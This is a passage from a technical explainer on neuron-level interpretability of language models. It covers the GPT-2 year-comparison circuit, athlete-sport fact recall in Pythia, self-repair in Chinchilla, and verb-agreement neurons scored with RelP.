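MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only act directly. MLP 8 works mostly as an intermediate layer, MLP 10 mostly as an output layer, and MLP 9 about equally as both. The six drops add up to 185% because they overlap, as the effects in the five-neuron network did.

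The logit lens alone would have been misleading about MLP 8. Under it, MLP 8's output promotes the start year, YY, which is a wrong answer, and does not favor later years. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after YY, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them.

The form in which the MLPs receive the start year is less clear. The researchers projected the MLPs' inputs onto the two directions in which they varied most and found the years in order along a curve. Removing those directions barely changed GPT-2's performance, even though the arrangement looks useful for comparing numbers. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. GPT-2 may therefore rely largely on some other encoding of the year.

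### Why no single neuron computes "greater than"

To find the important neurons in MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct route to the logits with its value from the 01 prompt and ranked the neurons by the change in the score. Most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect. They then applied the logit lens to the top neurons. This gives each neuron a fixed list of scores for the possible end years, which the neuron's activation scales for each start year.

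The fourth-ranked neuron favors later years whatever the start year. The third-ranked neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but has a distinct pattern for other start years. The tenth-ranked neuron lowers the scores of all end years when the start year is in about the last ten years of the century, which leaves few valid answers.

No single neuron can do the whole greater-than comparison. The boundary between promoted and suppressed years has to move with the start year, but a neuron's activation only scales its fixed list of scores, or flips their signs if the activation is negative. Either way, the boundary stays in the same place.

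Two neurons can move it together. Suppose an invented neuron P writes scores of −1, +1 and +1 for early, middle and late years, and another, Q, writes −1, −1 and +1:

| Start year | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

With more neurons, the boundary can move in smaller steps. In GPT-2, the summed contributions of the top 10 neurons in MLP 10 approximate greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the scores rise consistently between YY and YY + 1. Hanna and colleagues checked the top 10 by patching their direct routes at the same time, which accounts for the final normalisation, and got the same pattern with different magnitudes.

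*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compares how many units different methods need. A transcoder is a separately trained, sparser stand-in for an MLP layer, and its units are called features. The study ranked MLP 10's neurons and the features of a transcoder for that layer by how much their activations varied across 100 prompts with different start years. It then zeroed all but the top few and measured the probability difference.

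A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. But the transcoder never recovered all of it, and adding its 24th feature, which raises all years about equally, sharply lowered the score. The comparison may also overstate how many neurons GPT-2 needs, because zeroing a neuron removes any constant contribution it makes, and a neuron whose activation varies a lot doesn't necessarily have a large effect.

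The 2023 ranking measures each neuron's direct effect on the logits, not how neurons affect each other. It therefore leaves out the route through MLP 11 and doesn't show which neurons in MLPs 8 and 9 feed which neurons in MLP 10. The study identifies output neurons, but its evidence about intermediates is for whole MLPs.

### Where GPT-2 reuses the circuit

Hanna and colleagues next tried other prompts with the same kind of answer. For the prompts on which GPT-2 favored larger numbers, they ablated everything outside the original circuit and measured how much of that behavior remained.

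| Prompt | What GPT-2 favors | Kept by the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | larger numbers, correctly | 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | larger numbers, wrongly | over 90% |
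| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | larger numbers, wrongly | over 90% |

For the number sequence, adding MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which compares the components GPT-2 Small uses on 12 tasks, also groups the year and price versions together.

In the two cases where GPT-2 favored the wrong numbers, patching parts of the circuit with 01 inputs *improved* its answers. The circuit was also active when the prompt was a short list of random years, where any continuation was acceptable. GPT-2 mostly continued these lists with a number larger than the last one. The circuit could have solved "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 used different components and repeated YY.

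The circuit thus seems to push towards larger numbers in certain contexts, whether or not they fit the sentence. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether it has learned a general ordering of numbers or works as a lookup table of which years follow which. The circuit is made up of attention heads and whole MLPs, so these tests also don't show that each task uses the same neurons.

### Goodfire's replication with cross-layer transcoders

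Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisited the task with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes to one layer, while a cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Goodfire trained 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 Small's layers. It then followed the method of *Circuit Tracing* to build an attribution graph, which maps the estimated influence between features, for the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The Dallas case will explain these graphs. Goodfire selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens in the graph, and measured how strongly they promoted each end year on about 100 prompts with different start years.

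The replication recovered the broad outline. Many influential features promoted larger numbers, and the graph showed a dense set of connections from the "11" token to the final position. But the individual features differed from the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found:

- Some hardly responded to the start year. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, whatever the start year was.
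- Others were very narrow. One was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- One fairly influential feature worked against the task by promoting small numbers.
- A feature that ranked sixth for the answer "20" promoted even numbers after odd start years. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

The even-number feature has no clear counterpart in the 2023 study. It may be a part of GPT-2's computation that the earlier study did not find, or something the transcoder learned that plays little role in that computation. Goodfire's analysis relies on estimated influence and includes no interventions that would show which is true.

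The narrowness probably comes from the method. In a joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Goodfire and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute it to training, which rewards transcoders for using few features at a time. They also warn that transcoders can split a smooth arrangement of numbers into separate lookup features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found milder narrowing in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron were typically active about a third as often as the neuron. Goodfire also chose its features using a prompt with the start year 11, which favoured features specialised for 11. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

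The replication adds little about intermediate steps because Goodfire examined only features at the final position and did not work out how they pass the signal to one another. A cross-layer feature could also hide an intermediate step. If GPT-2 computes something in MLP 8 and transforms it in MLP 9, one feature can read the residual stream at layer 8 and write the final result directly into later layers. The output would be right, but the graph would omit the step through MLP 9.

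### How strong the evidence is

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit is sufficient by giving the rest of the model the 01 prompts. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. But the circuit includes four whole MLPs, which hold a third of GPT-2 Small's neurons, so the result does little to narrow down which neurons are sufficient.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested the circuit more strictly. The circuit matched the full model's behavior better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections did, so its connections are far from arbitrary. But its performance was still distinguishable from the full model's, and about half of its connections could be removed without making the match any worse.

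The evidence that the circuit is *necessary* is also good, but less clear-cut. When the circuit received the 01 prompts and the rest of the model received the original ones, the score fell to −36.6%, so GPT-2 now gave wrong years more probability than correct ones. But Shi and colleagues found that replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a changed prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This didn't happen when they replaced the activations with zeros, so the damage depends partly on the replacement values. They also found that the model without the circuit still had some information relevant to the task.

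Path patching gives the study's most direct evidence about particular connections. The 39% drop for MLP 8 comes from changing only what later MLPs receive from it, which is good evidence that those connections matter on these prompts. This evidence is about connections between whole MLPs, and the study has no comparable test of a connection between two neurons.

These results don't rule out other routes. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept all of GPT-2's MLPs, searched only for attention heads, and found a different set of heads that works almost as well. Its circuit scored 76.1% on the probability difference, compared with 76.8% for the 2023 circuit with all MLPs restored. Several heads copy the start year to the final position, so more than one selection of them may be enough.

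In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 more aggressively for alternative circuits. After finding one circuit for a task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something, they found two circuits that always gave the right answer. Each had over 1,100 connections, but they shared only 96. This is only indirect evidence about the year circuit, because greater-than was not among the nine tasks in their main comparison. Their search also selects connections that can produce the right answer when everything else is set to zero, and the intact model may not rely equally on each set found this way.

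## Recalling which sport an athlete plays

A model can compare years by following a rule, but it has to memorise that Michael Jordan plays basketball, because nothing in his name indicates the sport. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain neuron by neuron how a language model looks up such facts. They traced the lookup to five MLPs and ruled out the simplest account of how the neurons there work, but they did not find a complete account.

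### From a name to a sport

The Google DeepMind researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, using prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by one solved example about golf. They started with several thousand athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to limit the number of lucky guesses, but some probably remained, since guessing at random among three sports is right a third of the time.

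Neither half of a name is enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but a "Michael Duncan" might not. The researchers found that Pythia handles this in three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position, where the residual stream then holds roughly the sum of the two.
2. MLPs 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector that contains the sport in a simple form, so that a fixed set of weights can read it off.
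3. Later attention heads, above all head 20 of layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt and raise its logit.

They found the heads by path patching backwards from the logits, as in the study of years. Then they replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often the simplified model still gave the right sport.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
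| Sport read at layer 16 with fixed weights taken from head 20 | 98% |
| Sport read after layer 6 instead | about 90% |
| Also without the text before the name, and without attention from layer 2 on | 85% |

This leaves a stack of five MLPs at a single token position, which takes in a sum of name tokens and outputs a sport. The stack is much smaller than the whole model but still has about 50,000 neurons.

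### Two accounts of the lookup

Nanda and colleagues called their first hypothesis *single-step detokenization*, where detokenization means combining several tokens into one concept. A single neuron can do this for one athlete by computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. The neuron is active only when both names are present.

Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so under the hypothesis each neuron responds to many athletes. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan − 1) is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. But it is also wrongly active for "Tim Jordan", and when the input is Michael Jordan, it promotes facts about Tim Duncan too.

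The model could tolerate these mistakes through *constructive interference*. Each athlete activates a different group of neurons, and all the neurons in the group promote the correct fact, while their errors point in different directions. Suppose that an invented basketball player activates four neurons, each of which also serves one other athlete:

| Neuron | Other athlete's sport | Baseball | Basketball | Football |
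|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseball | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | football | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | baseball | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | football | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum | | +2 | +4 | +2 |

Each neuron alone leaves two sports tied, but their sum favors basketball. The scheme depends on the other four athletes playing a variety of sports. If they all played baseball, baseball would also get 4 and the errors would no longer cancel.

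In this account, each neuron reads the name tokens directly and writes facts directly, without depending on any other neuron, so a single MLP could replace all five.

The second hypothesis, *hash and lookup*, adds an intermediate step, motivated by a limitation of any neuron that reads the summed names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan together give the neuron the same total input as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both pairs contain the same four names. So if both real players push the neuron above its threshold, at least one of the swapped names must too.

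Earlier neurons could remove this problem by turning each full name into its own vector (a "hash"), nearly perpendicular to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later neurons would then look up facts from the hashes. For example, a baseball neuron's reading vector could be the sum of all the baseball players' hashes. Every later lookup would depend on the hashing neurons, so they would be shared intermediates on a large scale.

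### Cutting only the connections between MLPs

If single-step detokenization is right, the five MLPs work in parallel and the connections between them don't matter. The Google DeepMind researchers tested this by cutting the connection between each pair of MLPs. To cut the one from MLP 2 to MLP 4, for instance, they gave MLP 4 an average value in place of MLP 2's actual output. The attention heads that extract the sport still received the actual output, so the cut didn't change MLP 2's direct contribution to the answer.

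Performance dropped significantly, especially when the connection started at MLP 2. The results were similar when the replacement values came from another athlete instead of an average. Later MLPs therefore seem to use something that MLP 2 produces.

The size of the measured drop depended on the metric. Accuracy is how often the model ranks the right answer first. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If a cut lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. In the experiment, the cuts changed accuracy much less than they changed the loss or a measure of how far the whole output distribution had shifted.

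Constructive interference makes such a gap likely. Removing neuron 1 from the invented example leaves baseball with 1, basketball with 3 and football with 2. Basketball's lead falls from 2 to 1, but it still wins, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neuron 1 does nothing.

The cuts alone don't prove that MLP 2 computes anything useful about the athlete. It might change every name in the same way, such as by doubling the surname's contribution, and later MLPs might depend on the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then disrupt the later MLPs even though MLP 2 had not combined the two names. The researchers therefore ran two more tests.

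The first experiment used nine facts that Pythia knew about Michael Jordan. A neuron that recognises his name and writes everything known about him should matter equally for all nine. The researchers replaced the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time with their average values and compared each neuron's effects on the nine facts. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts. Only the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992) showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both are years.

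The other test measured where the model combines the two names. For any neuron, one can compute

> excess = activation for Michael Jordan − average for other Jordans − average for other Michaels + average for everyone else

The excess is 0 if the neuron only adds up separate contributions from the two names, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. The researchers calculated how much of each neuron's excess arose in its own GELU, and how much of that reached head 20 of layer 16 directly. This direct portion typically made up only about 23% of the total excess reaching the head. Many neurons that write to the head therefore receive inputs in which earlier MLPs have already combined the names.

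The researchers consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenization, but they are wary of it because the calculation takes differences of differences and required many judgement calls, such as how to treat neurons with a negative excess before the GELU. However, the three tests have different weaknesses, and all count against the simple version of the hypothesis.

### A partial hash and a baseball neuron

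The hash and lookup hypothesis fit the results better, but not in its pure form. A simple classifier trained on the summed name tokens already identified the sport about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Accuracy then improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5. If the early MLPs only scrambled names, the sport would not be readable from the residual stream until the lookup began. The early MLPs also wrote larger vectors for known names than for unknown ones, although a pure hash would treat all names alike.

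The researchers also found some support for hashing. They took the average of an MLP's outputs for two real athletes and compared it with the average for the same names with the surnames swapped. For a linear MLP, the two averages would be identical. On a scale where 0% means identical and 100% means that the swapped names are no closer than random ones, the MLPs mostly scored 60–70%. MLPs with shuffled weights scored only 20–40%, so training seems to have made the MLPs break up the sum more than an arbitrary nonlinear layer would. This doesn't show that breaking up the sum is their main function.

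Neuron 6045 in layer 5 distinguished baseball players from other athletes more clearly than any other single neuron. In random pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowered the typical probability of "baseball" from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, for a probability of about 57%. Removing this one neuron out of 50,000 therefore has a visible effect, but the model can usually still recall the sport.

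This neuron partly amplifies a signal from earlier neurons, because its reading and written vectors are fairly similar (cosine similarity 0.456). With the known baseball directions removed from its reading vector, it still separated baseball players from others 83% of the time, so it also draws on other information about the athlete. In more general text, it was active in contexts about baseball, but also on the word "External" in "External Links".

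A mixture fits these results best, with the early MLPs producing a vector specific to the name that already contains some information about the sport, and later MLPs strengthening that information. The researchers favour something like this but admit that it is extremely hard to falsify, because almost any pattern of gradual improvement would be compatible with it.

Nanda and colleagues gave up on a full explanation after six or seven person-months of work. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a table that maps names to facts, and studying how later layers use the result. They argue that a network that follows a rule must represent the rule's steps somewhere, whereas one that memorises arbitrary pairs needs no meaningful steps, only the inputs and increasingly good versions of the answer. Small networks they trained to memorise random labels were no easier to interpret.

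The argument is plausible for athletes and their sports, but one failed attempt can't establish it. The sample was also small, with 1,500 facts to constrain an account of 50,000 neurons. Nanda and colleagues expect that recall in several steps, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, may work differently. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative, said that little work had built on them, and named transcoders as one alternative worth pursuing.

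### Query neurons that activate value neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by how much they contribute to recalling a fact, without trying to explain how the neurons compute it. They call a neuron that contributes directly to the answer a *value neuron*, and one that helps activate value neurons a *query neuron*. These correspond roughly to output and intermediate neurons. They also split each attention head into units, each with a reading vector and a written vector, and count these units as neurons.

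A value neuron's score for the correct token is

> log p(token, with the neuron's vector added) − log p(token, without it)

Both probabilities come from applying the logit lens to the residual stream at the neuron's layer. Unlike the ordinary lens on the neuron's vector alone, this score also depends on what the stream already contains. The difference was modest in Llama-7B, an older Meta model. Zeroing the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2%, compared with 10.8% for ten neurons chosen by the ordinary lens.

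Yu and Ananiadou find query neurons by scoring each earlier neuron's direct contribution to a value neuron's input, a_i × (w_down,i · w_in,j). This formula ignores the value neuron's nonlinearity, which they argue seldom changes the ranking. It also uses only one reading vector, whereas each gated MLP neuron in Llama-7B has two.

The prompts were questions about languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers and months, and the models were GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. Small groups of neurons had very large effects:

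| Neurons set to zero | Drop in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 300 value neurons (200 attention, 100 MLP) | about 99% in both models |
| 300 random neurons | 0.14% |
| 1,000 MLP query neurons | 95% in both models |
| 1,000 random neurons | 1.1% |

The thousand query neurons are well under 1% of either model's MLP neurons. They mostly act through attention. MLP neurons in the early and middle layers activate attention neurons in the middle-to-late layers, which then activate MLP neurons near the end. Several of these attention layers scored highly both for activating later neurons and for promoting the answer directly, so the two roles overlap here too.

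Yu and Ananiadou don't count how many value neurons each query neuron feeds. They score a query neuron by summing its contributions to 200 attention value neurons, so a high score could come from a strong effect on a few of them or a weak effect on nearly all. They do measure a different property, how often the same neurons recur across prompts. In Llama-7B, on average only 5.2% of the top 300 query neurons stayed in the top 300 for more than half of the prompts of one type, compared with 14.1% of the value neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the figures were 15.7% and 27.6%. Query neurons therefore seem to be more specific to the individual question than value neurons are.

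Query neurons are also harder to interpret. Under the logit lens, most value neurons promoted words related to the answer, but only a few query neurons did, which fits their role as intermediate neurons.

The 95% drop shows that the query neurons are necessary as a group, but not that their effect runs through the value neurons. Testing that would require cutting only the connections from query to value neurons, as the Google DeepMind researchers did for whole MLPs. Yu and Ananiadou's interventions don't isolate those connections.

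### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a route look weaker than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the top token's logit, using the logit lens, and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

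For most layers and prompts, the second number was smaller than the first. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also damage the layers that depend on it. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed.

They found two kinds of compensation. After they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 promoted the correct token more strongly than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In addition, some late MLPs normally push the top token's logit down, and they pushed less when the token had less support. Invented numbers show how these combine:

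| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact model | After ablating the early layer |
|---|---|---|
| Early attention layer | 10 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 2 | 5 |
| Late MLP | −6 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 |

The early layer contributes 10 directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 3, because later layers make up for the other 7, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues found the same share in Chinchilla's middle layers, where the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was tightest at layer 23, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variation in how later layers changed, which measures how predictable the response was rather than how much of the logit was restored.

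The backup neuron K did the same thing in the five-neuron network, and the same remedy works here. If the later layers keep their normal outputs while the early layer's contribution changes, the logit in the table falls by the full 10. This doesn't make 10 the layer's "true" importance, because in the intact model the late MLP cancels part of what the layer adds.

Self-repair is a particular problem for automated searches such as ACDC, which may delete an important connection because a good backup keeps its measured effect below the threshold. McGrath and colleagues note that compensation is usually incomplete, so the searches should still detect some effect. Self-repair may also have affected the test with nine facts about Michael Jordan, as the Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge, because the test removed neurons one at a time and left the others able to compensate. The 70% figure can't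 be used to correct the test's results, since McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, and removing a single neuron may trigger much more or much less compensation.

The cause of self-repair is uncertain. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units and so rewards a model for having spares. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training might occasionally break a component and so reward backups in a similar way, but they call this conjecture. They mention another possible explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

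## Matching verbs to subjects

In English, the verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". To choose the right form, a language model has to keep track of this one fact across any nouns between the subject and the verb. The signal is simple, which makes it easier to follow than a fact about an athlete, and researchers have traced it to individual neurons in Gemma, Llama and Pythia models.

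### One attention head and its readers in Gemma 2B

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In one pair, the subject "executive" takes the verb "has" and "executives" takes "have". The paper uses activation patching between the two sentences in Gemma 2B to measure how far each component moves the logits towards the other sentence's verb.

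Head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect of any attention head at the final position. Most of the direct contribution to the logits came from MLPs 13 to 16, and within MLP 13 it came mainly from neuron 2069. This neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when its activation is negative.

Like a neuron, a head adds a vector to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to a later neuron's input is also a dot product. The dot product of the head's output with neuron 2069's up vector was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar patterns for neurons 971, 4408 and 7540 in MLP 16 and neuron 1138 in MLP 17. One head therefore supplies the subject's number to at least five neurons in three layers.

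Neuron 1138 works differently from neuron 2069 because the head also affects its gate. For a singular subject, the head pushes the gate input below zero, so the neuron writes almost nothing. For a plural subject, the head raises the gate input and lowers the up input, which makes the activation negative.

The negative activation promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, such as Spanish "continúan", Italian "sembrano" and French "ont". Neuron 2069 therefore helps with both singular and plural verbs, and neuron 1138 only with plural ones.

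These dot products leave out the rest of each neuron's input, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not cut the connections from the head to individual neurons. The evidence for each connection is therefore weaker than the evidence for the head.

They did test the head's output directly. On English sentences, this output varied most along a direction that separated singular from plural subjects. Adding that direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced "es", "era" and "fue" among the ten most likely next tokens, while most of the other tokens stayed in the list.

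English and Spanish share the direction that represents number and the head that writes it. They also share two weaker heads in layer 17, one supporting the correct verb and the other working against it. In both languages, MLP 13 has the largest total effect of any MLP. The main difference is in the neurons that read the number signal. MLP 17 contributes much more in Spanish, partly through neurons like 1138. Some of these neurons also affect verbs in more than one language. For example, when neuron 2069 promotes "is" after a singular subject, it also promotes a few plural verbs in other languages, including French "gardent".

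Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction completely reversed the preference only when the Spanish subject was plural.

### How to score a circuit

In Gemma, the search began with the most influential components. Arora and colleagues instead scored every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and tested how few of them were enough. They used four types of sentence from an existing benchmark:

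| Where the verb comes | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the subject | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

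For each type, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the selection on 40 others. Their basic measure, m, is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. Their ablations use averages over the dataset. The two scores for a circuit are

> faithfulness = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

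> completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

"Everything" means every unit of the kind under study, such as all MLP neurons, and the rest of the model keeps running. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with all neurons ablated. If m is 4.6 when only the circuit is kept, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 90%. If m is 1.2 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.2/4, or 5%. A perfect circuit has 100% faithfulness and 0% completeness, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

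The averages keep what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. A faithful circuit in this test therefore carries the information that differs between sentences, above all the subject's number. It need not contain everything the model uses to produce a verb.

### Activations or outputs

In each of Llama's MLPs, the down-projection matrix turns 14,336 neuron activations into an output of 4,096 numbers. The matrix is made up of the vectors that the neurons write. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often treated the 4,096 output numbers as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality.

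This is probably because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, so a model can use a single activation for a specific purpose. The down-projection then spreads the result across the MLP's output. If one neuron represents whether the subject is singular or plural, the vector it writes has thousands of nonzero entries, and other neurons also contribute to each entry of the output. Preserving that one signal therefore requires keeping a large part of the output.

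Arora and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the importance scores they measured fit it. Scores varied more and had more extreme values for activations than for output entries, so the top few activations accounted for more of their total. The important activations were spread through the layers, while the important output entries were mostly in the last two.

### Estimating importance from gradients

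Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so ablating them one at a time at every token position would take far too many runs. Gradients can be used to estimate each neuron's effect at once. The gradient measures how fast m changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change in activation gives an estimate of the effect on m.

The prediction is often wrong because the slope can change as the neuron's activation changes. In the invented network, raising M from 0 to 1 adds 3 to logit A, all of it through O1. Raising M from 1 to 2 adds 5 because O2 is also above its threshold. The gradient at M = 2 is 5, so the predicted drop in A from removing M is 10, but the actual drop is 8.

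*Integrated gradients* averages the slope over several steps between the two activations. In the example, the slope is 3 for half the way and 5 for the other half, so the average is 4 and the estimate, 4 × 2 = 8, is exact. The slopes are less regular in a model with many layers, and each step needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients. Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

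They compared this with RelP (relevance patching), which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and which Arora and colleagues had developed independently at about the same time. RelP runs the model normally but simplifies the backward pass:

1. It freezes the normalisation divisors, as in the neuron-to-neuron formula.
2. It freezes the attention patterns in the same way.
3. It freezes the factor 1/(1 + e^(−x)) in SiLU, so that SiLU only multiplies its input x by a constant.
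4. It halves the gradient wherever a gated neuron multiplies its gate input by its up input. This is called the half rule.

A single backward pass through this simplified model gives the gradient for every neuron, and the score is

> RelP score = (activation on the original − activation on the counterfactual) × gradient of m in the simplified model

The half rule is needed because a gated neuron is still a product of two inputs after step 3. For example, a neuron with a gate input of 3 and an up input of 2 has an activation of 5.72. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.72 for each, so the total is twice the activation. Doubling the stream that such a neuron reads would quadruple its activation, and for any function that behaves this way, input times gradient is twice the output. Without the half rule, credit would double each time it passed back through a gated MLP, so ten layers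 would multiply it by 1,024.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the same rule as

> ½ × (gate × up) + ½ × Freeze(gate × up)

The value is unchanged, but only the first half passes a gradient back. The rule always divides the credit equally between the gate and up inputs. This equal split is a convention and doesn't measure which input mattered more.

With the half rule, the credit at each layer adds up to the same total. Arora and colleagues also call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. It doesn't guarantee that a neuron's score equals the effect of removing it. In the invented network, RelP gives M a score of 10, G's direct connection 3 and the two thresholds together −5. These add up to the correct total of 8, but M's score is as wrong as the plain gradient's. The scores are useful for choosing candidates, which Arora and colleagues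 then tested by ablation in the unmodified model.

### About 200 neurons

On the agreement sentences, about 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same quality, even with ten times as many backward passes. A neuron used at two token positions counts twice, so the number of different neurons may be somewhat smaller.

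Arora and colleagues also compared the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers have often preferred SAE features because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP.

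Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model itself. An SAE only approximates the original vector, so the comparison allowed SAE circuits to include the remaining error as an extra unit, which nobody can interpret. The main findings also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

RelP also worked when it compared each neuron's activation with zero instead of with its activation on a matching counterfactual sentence. This matters outside grammar, where it is often unclear what the counterfactual sentence would be.

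RelP's advantage over other gradient methods may be limited to small units such as neurons. On a benchmark that scores circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs in Llama 3.1, RelP and a much simpler gradient method had the same average error, 0.08.

Arora and colleagues looked more closely at a 500-unit circuit for the sentences with prepositional phrases. At the subject, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and related to whether a noun was singular or plural. Just before the verb, they were mostly in the last layers and related to the form of the verb. Some neurons appeared at more than one position, such as neuron 12056 of layer 19, which had a notable score at the subject, the preposition and the last noun.

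The automatic descriptions of these neurons also depend on the sign of the activation. For neuron 725 in layer 19, the description of positive activations is about production processes in chemistry, which seems irrelevant to grammar, while the description of negative activations lists French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va".

Even 200 neurons are too many to interpret one by one. In *ADAG* (2026), the same researchers automated more of the process by grouping the neurons in a traced circuit and generating a description for each group.

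### Scoring the connections

A list of neurons doesn't show which neuron affects which. Arora and colleagues therefore extended RelP to pairs. For an earlier neuron s and a later neuron t, the connection score is

> score(s → t) = activation of s × gradient of t's activation with respect to s

This score estimates how much of t's activation comes from s. It is hard to compare across targets, because a large contribution to an unimportant neuron matters little. They therefore rescale it:

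> flow(s → t) = score(s → t) / activation of t × RelP score of t

The first part is the share of t's activation that comes from s, and the second is t's contribution to the output. If s supplies 1.5 of an activation of 6, and t contributes 2 logits, the flow is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 logits. Dividing by t's activation also keeps the share positive when both numbers are negative. If s supplies −1.5 of an activation of −6, its share is still 0.25.

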